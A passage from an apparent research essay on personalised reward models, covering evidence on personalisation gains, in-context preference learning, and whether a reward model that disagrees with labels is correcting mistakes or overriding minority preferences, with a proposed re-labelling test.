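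Personalisation helps much less when people mostly agree. Dong and colleagues also tested five real labellers of Reddit summaries. Each labeller agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, and most methods performed about the same. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), descriptions of real users based on their past choices significantly improved prompted language models but only slightly improved trained reward models. Most real users would therefore probably notice smaller gains than those measured with simulated users who have opposite tastes.

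Ordinary text can sometimes replace the labels. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses a person's past reviews to rank possible texts for them. The system matched a leading method that needed labelled pairs from each user. Reviews contain a person's opinions in their own words, so they may be more useful for ranking texts than Facebook posts are for a personality test.

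Models can also learn to follow individual examples more closely. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a reward model to infer preferences from comparisons in its prompt. Its accuracy on the RM-Bench benchmark rose from 60.5% to 70.8% when it was given more comparisons. In a test on moral dilemmas, the researchers reversed a varying share of the example comparisons, and the model's choices tracked that share more closely than a language-model judge's did. Barreto and colleagues saw no such response from Gemini and GPT-4o, which had no special training for their task. This flexibility also carries a risk, since the model can follow a harmful user's preferences too. Dong and colleagues found that adapting a reward model to individuals could lower its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

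### Correction or override?

Resistance to a label can be useful, because a tired labeller may click the wrong answer and the reward model could then represent the person's wishes better than the label does. *SEAL* contains some evidence of this. The replies in a pair were often hard to tell apart, and resistance was more common when the rejected reply had good qualities or the chosen one had bad ones. GPT-4's agreement with the reward model is weaker evidence, because the two models could share a mistake.

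Reward models can learn despite random errors in their labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained with half its labels replaced by random ones still scored 0.757 on a clean benchmark where guessing gives 0.5. With only random labels, it scored 0.532, so its prior alone did not supply the right preferences. Presumably, the model overcame the bad labels by learning a pattern from the good ones, and its prior affected which patterns were easy to learn.

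The same process can erase a minority's preferences. If one labeller in ten has the opposite taste to the other nine, the pooled labels used to train a reward model appear to have a 10% error rate. Smoothing out the apparent errors discards the tenth person's real preferences. Recording who gave each label helps distinguish disagreement from error. Someone who clicked at random would agree with the majority about half the time, so the simulated user who agreed only 33% of the time must have had consistent preferences.

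The most direct test is to show people the resisted pairs again, after enough time for them to forget their first answers. Suppose people express their real preference 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. They would repeat a correct label 80% of the time and a mistaken one 20% of the time. If a share $f$ of the resisted labels are mistakes, the overall rate of repetition is

$$0.8(1-f) + 0.2f = 0.8 - 0.6f$$

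A rate of 35% would mean that three-quarters of the resisted labels were mistakes and the reward model was mostly correcting them, while a rate of 80% would mean that it was overriding real preferences. The researchers should mix in pairs that the model did not resist, to measure how consistent people are and to avoid hinting that they got something wrong.

Training reward models from several base models on the same labels would add a useful check. If only the Llama version's prediction contradicts a label, a leaning inherited from Llama is a likely cause. If every version's prediction contradicts it, the label may be wrong, but the models may also share a bias, so the person's second answer should still determine which label to use.
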